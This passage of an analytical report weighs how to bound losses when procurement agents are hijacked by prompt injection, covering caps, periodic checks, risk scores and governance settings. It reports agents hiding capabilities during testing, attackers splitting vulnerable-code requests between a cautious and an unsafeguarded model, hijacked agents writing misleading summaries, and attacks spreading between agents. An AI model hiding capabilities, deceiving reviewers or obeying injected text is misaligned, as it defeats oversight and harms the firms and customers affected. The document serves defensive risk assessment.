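The 1% limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. An attack of a kind that nobody tried could succeed every time. If the 300 attacks were 30 basic attacks with ten wordings each, and all ten wordings always succeeded or failed together, the test would be worth only 30 trials and the limit would rise to nearly 10%.

Testing agents one at a time can also understate the risk. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe an experiment by Jones and colleagues, who tried to get two models to write vulnerable code. One was capable but cautious, and the other was weaker but had lost its safeguards. Each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time. When an attacker split the work between them, the success rate was 43%.

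The supplier's agent may also behave well only during testing. Reid and colleagues note that testers can prove an agent has a capability by observing it once, but cannot prove that it lacks one if the agent has a reason to hide it. Test results also go out of date. In their example, a booking agent passes a test alongside a handful of others, but six months later it competes with dozens of agents that use new strategies.

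### The worst case

To calculate a worst case, suppose the payment agent can spend up to $2,000 a day without a person's approval, and the bank enforces this cap. Once a week, an accountant gets the payment records directly from the bank and compares them with orders that staff have confirmed. Even an attacker who controls every agent and evades every detector can then steal at most $2,000 a day for seven days, or $14,000, before the accountant's next check.

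In general, the bound is

daily cap × (days between checks + days needed to respond).

If the staff need two days to stop the payments after a check, the bound rises to $18,000. If they respond at once but check twice a week, the longest gap is four days and the bound falls to $8,000. More frequent checks would barely affect the expected loss, because they would do little about thefts of $500 that are over in a moment.

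The same approach works for tools other than payments. David C recommends assuming that an attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. The manufacturer can then assess the risk without knowing how easily the model can be fooled. He also passes on a rule from a public discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that an LLM processing information from someone should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, an agent reading a supplier's web page could not pay anyone or change the list of approved accounts, because the supplier could not do so either.

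### What the $14,000 bound assumes

The cap has to cover every way that money can leave the company. If five agents can each spend $2,000 a day, the company could lose up to $70,000 a week. It would be risky to assume that an attacker controls only one of them. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues explain that security specialists normally assume the worst case, in which a single adversary controls all the compromised machines, and suggest treating compromised agents the same way. A single cap on the agents' total spending limits the loss however many of them an attacker controls.

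The cap also has to apply at the moment the agent makes each commitment. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then notices that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent had checked the limit only when it began negotiating several days earlier, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Because the deal is with another company, the buyer cannot simply undo it and has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A bank's cap would have stopped the payment, but the agent could still have promised to pay.

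The bound holds only if the weekly check reveals the theft. Bank records obtained separately will show a payment to an unknown account, if the accountant's list of genuine accounts does not come from the shared memory, which the attacker may have changed. They will not reveal the kind of overcharge described earlier, because the accounts still balance. A 10% overcharge on every price the agent pays would take about $180 of each day's $2,000, or about $45,000 over 250 working days, which is more than three times the bound.

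Finally, someone has to close the gap after the check. Otherwise, an attacker can return the following week and take another $14,000, so the bound applies to each unnoticed attack, not to a whole year.

Caps also have drawbacks. Under this one, the manufacturer cannot pay for a $40,000 bracket order unless a person approves it, and the bound does not cover that person's mistakes. Reid and colleagues recommend hard limits on an agent's rate of actions, use of resources and tool calls, but acknowledge that choosing the thresholds is difficult.

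### Harms that a cap does not cover

Leaked information can't be capped at a daily amount, as a bank caps payments. *RATION* (2026) instead proposes giving each access by an agent a risk score, adding up the scores over a task, and having ordinary software block any access that would take the total past a threshold. In the purchasing system, reading an unknown website might add one point, opening the customer list five, and writing to an outside address three. With a threshold of eight, an agent that had read the website and opened the list could not then send a message outside, because that would bring its total to nine.

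Adding up risk points across an agent's actions catches combinations that a rule about single actions would miss, and an injected instruction cannot change how the software adds them. But the points reflect someone's judgement of risk rather than measured loss. An agent could stay under the threshold and still leak one damaging fact, such as the lack of another bidder.

Limits on actions also do not prevent people from making bad decisions. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for confining agents that manage computer systems, lists risks that its limits reduce but do not eliminate. An agent can take a permitted action that is wrong in the circumstances, such as restarting a service that should keep running. A hijacked agent can write misleading summaries or propose subtly harmful changes, and then only the quality of human review protects the system. In the purchasing example,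 a false summary might persuade a manager to sign a three-year contract with a dishonest supplier, and no cap on the payment agent would prevent that loss.

The design has to let agents send data to the provider that runs the model, so anything confidential that an agent reads may leave with that data. The manufacturer can limit what agents read and agree with the provider on how the provider handles the data. The software that enforces the limits may also contain flaws, and its many rules may start to conflict as people change them.

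### Where an average misleads

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues list dimensions along which attacks on multi-agent systems vary, to show which kinds of defence can work against them. These dimensions also help decide whether an average is good enough. The table applies most of them to the purchasing system. "Spread" combines how much of the system an attack affects and whether it passes from agent to agent.

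| Dimension | An average may suffice | A worst case is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Staff eventually discover nearly every theft | Some attacks never appear in the records |
| Spread | The damage stays with one agent | Agents pass the attack on |
| Time horizon | The attack is over after one order | The attacker behaves well for months first |
| Attributability | The manufacturer can find the thief and recover money | Nobody can trace the attack, so the thief can return |
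| Reversibility | Staff can cancel the payment or correct the entry | A secret has left the company |

An average of past incidents works well for estimating the risk from duplicate invoices, because they are common, easy to find and usually recoverable. It leaves out undetectable attacks entirely, so it is a poor guide to the risk they pose.

Averages are also misleading when incidents can spread between agents. Suppose 99 incidents each affect one agent and cost $500, while the hundredth spreads through the network and costs $100,000. The average is about $1,500, three times the cost of a normal incident but far too little to cover the large one. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite work by Gu and colleagues in which a single manipulated image could infect up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents, so a network a thousand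 times larger would take only a few more steps to infect.

Past behaviour is a poor predictor of future losses when an agent plans over a long time horizon. A supplier might deliver honestly for two years to get a large advance payment, and each delivery would lower the manufacturer's estimate of the risk.

According to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, attribution becomes harder each time one agent delegates work to another, and is impossible without traceable identifiers. They add that how reversible an action is determines where designers need hard stops and human approval, and which actions they should never leave to an agent alone.

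These difficulties compound, so an attack that is hard to detect, spreads between agents, takes months and cannot be undone is much harder to defend against than one that is difficult in only one of these ways. A theft that is hard to detect but easy to reverse, for example, does little lasting harm once someone finds it. The manufacturer should therefore look at all the dimensions together before relying on an average.

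### Who can act on the remaining risk

The manufacturer can cap its own payment agent but not a supplier's. In their framework for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the rules that any two agents are certain to share. One organisation may govern all the agents, several organisations may operate under agreed rules, or agents may meet in an open environment without a common authority.

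| | One organisation | Several under agreed rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can act | The organisation | Each for its own agents, and the contract or platform for what passes between them | Each for its own agents, and nobody for the whole |
| Information integrity | Fixed message formats and source labels on shared files | Shared formats and definitions, with labels that follow data between firms | Each firm treats outside content as untrusted |
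| Identity | An identifier for every running agent, tied to a named owner | A shared identity system | Voluntary standards, with no issuer that everyone trusts |
| Monitoring | Logs of all agents | Pooled data from all the firms | Each firm sees only its own agents |

An organisation that governs every agent can change, pause or shut down any of them, so it can act on most of the remaining risk itself. Its main difficulty is keeping up with the work of reviewing them. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and having the system slow down or pause less important agents when the work exceeds it. They also warn that a company's system can come to include agents the company does not govern without the company noticing. This can happen, for example, when a manufacturer's supplier replaces its sales staff with an agent.

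When several organisations share a system, an infection may look like a minor anomaly to each of them, and only someone who combines their data can see the pattern. Reid and colleagues describe a similar approach to bank fraud, a 2025 trial run by the payment network Swift in which 13 banks improved detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. A contract or platform can also require a waiting period before a deal becomes final, joint tests of the whole system and a procedure for disputes. A single buyer cannot impose any of these on its suppliers' agents.

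In open environments, there is no one to perform several of these functions. No authority can issue identities to all agents, and a company running one platform cannot stop a failure spreading through others. Moltbook, the social platform for agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but researchers could link them to only about 17,000 people. The number of agents supporting a claim there is therefore a poor guide to how many independent people support it.

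Reid and colleagues compare the missing identity service to Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues certificates to websites and helped make encrypted connections nearly universal. Agents have no equivalent yet. For now, a company can give its agent a narrow task, deal only through infrastructure it trusts, and limit how much it risks on any unknown agent.

The purchasing system spans all three settings. The manufacturer governs its own agents, has contracts with regular suppliers and finds new ones on the open web. The manufacturer could therefore let the payment agent spend more with suppliers under contract than with new ones.

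The framework is more useful for assigning responsibility than for estimating risk. Reid and colleagues present a selection of measures that could in principle help, but they do not measure how much each one helps. They also leave out cases in which the people behind an agent break the rules they agreed to, such as a supplier whose owners set out to cheat. The manufacturer therefore cannot assume that measures designed for misbehaving agents will also work against dishonest firms.

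### How officials and developers treat the risk

In a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C tells security teams and the people responsible for a system's risks that no product can fully remove the risk of prompt injection, so they should beware of any that claims to "stop" it. He advises them to reduce its likelihood and impact instead. He adds that if the remaining risk is too high for a system, that system may not be a good use for an LLM.

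David C fears that companies will repeat the history of SQL injection with AI. In SQL injection, an attacker hides a database command in ordinary input. Security researchers first described it in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. It took a decade of break-ins and leaks before better defaults made the attacks rare. Waiting for a fix would be riskier with AI, because one may never come.

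Reid and colleagues take a similar approach but do not prescribe particular controls. They write that an organisation may accept a higher failure rate where the possible harm is minor, but that a high-stakes system needs more and stronger controls. The Australian government commissioned their report, which, according to its disclaimer, does not commit the government to any course of action.

OpenAI's statement and Anthropic's success rates, both reported earlier, show that developers also accept that some attacks will succeed. Officials and developers therefore largely agree that the risk will remain, but they emphasise different parts of it. Developers mostly report how often attacks succeed, which they can measure because they have the model. They cannot say how much damage a successful attack would do, because that depends on the tools and data each customer connects.

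An attack success rate of 0.2% may be acceptable for an agent that summarises product reviews but not for one that controls a company's bank account. A customer therefore cannot rely on a developer's judgement that a model is safe enough. The customer has to combine the published rate with its own estimate of the damage a successful attack could do, and calculate the worst case.

### Who may accept a risk that falls on others

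An organisation that deploys agents may not bear all the losses when they fail. Suppose each of the ten successful attacks a year also exposes customers' data and costs those customers $2,000. The manufacturer loses $5,000 a year and its customers lose $20,000. A safeguard that prevented all ten attacks for $10,000 a year would save $15,000 overall, but the manufacturer would be $5,000 worse off if it bought the safeguard.

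There are still good reasons to leave the decision to the deploying organisation, as Reid and colleagues do in their general approach. The organisation knows what its agents do and what they can reach. The same failure can justify very different controls in two deployments, so a general rule might be too strict for one and too lax for the other. The organisation also loses customers if it is careless.

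That last incentive is weak when customers cannot tell who harmed them, and weaker still when the organisation profits from the failure. For example, agents that set prices may learn to keep them high without being told to. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by about 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms were not LLMs and had no direct means of communication. In such cases, Reid and colleagues say the shared agreement should make the controls compulsory rather than leave them to the deploying organisation's judgement.

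The same issue arises with private individuals. A person who installs an agent at home can accept the risk without asking a compliance department, but if the agent becomes infected, it may infect companies that never accepted that risk.

Making deployers pay for the harm would correct the incentive if victims could identify the deployers responsible. Reid and colleagues point out that some harms result from many reasonable actions, so a victim has no decisive contributor to hold responsible. They make no policy recommendations and leave such cases to lawyers and regulators. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that securing agents has to include political decisions, such as how to weigh social welfare against economic growth.

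When the risk to customers' data is included, the calculation supports some outside control. A company's willingness to accept a risk is not good evidence that the risk is worth taking unless the company would bear most of the harm. A supplier can negotiate its share of the risk in a contract, but a customer whose data the manufacturer holds usually cannot.

### When not to deploy

Following David C, the manufacturer should not use an LLM where it cannot tolerate the remaining risk. This is clearest when the harm would be severe and irreversible, no hard limit contains it, and no independent check would reveal the attack in time. Letting agents choose brackets for a bridge based on a supplier's own load test would meet all these conditions, unlike letting them buy $500 of office supplies.

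People also fall for false invoices, so it is reasonable to compare agents with human buyers when losses are frequent and small. If the manufacturer's human buyers lose $20,000 a year to fraud, agents with an expected loss of $5,000 look like an improvement. For large losses, this comparison overlooks the shared flaws that Reid and colleagues describe in agents of the same design. Copies of one agent could all fall for the same trick on the same day, which is unlikely among human buyers, so the agents' worst case still matters.

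Some companies already refuse to deploy agents, though not always because they have calculated the risk. According to Reid and colleagues, many agent projects never leave the experimental stage because risk assessors will not approve a system whose possible actions nobody can list. The usual solution is to restrict the agent until someone can list its possible actions, which removes much of its flexibility.

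Reid and colleagues mention two alternatives. People could approve each of the agent's plans instead of approving the agent once, or the organisation could treat the agent like an apprentice and give it more responsibility as it builds a good record. Approving every plan brings back the problem of overworked reviewers. A good record has the same weakness as a test without failures, because 300 honest purchases do not rule out a failure rate of 1%. A patient attacker may also be waiting for the agent's limit to rise. Unlike an apprentice, the agent cannot be held to account.

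The manufacturer can deploy only part of the system. For the bridge, its agents could still find suppliers and compare delivery dates, while an engineer orders a load test from an independent laboratory and a person signs the contract.
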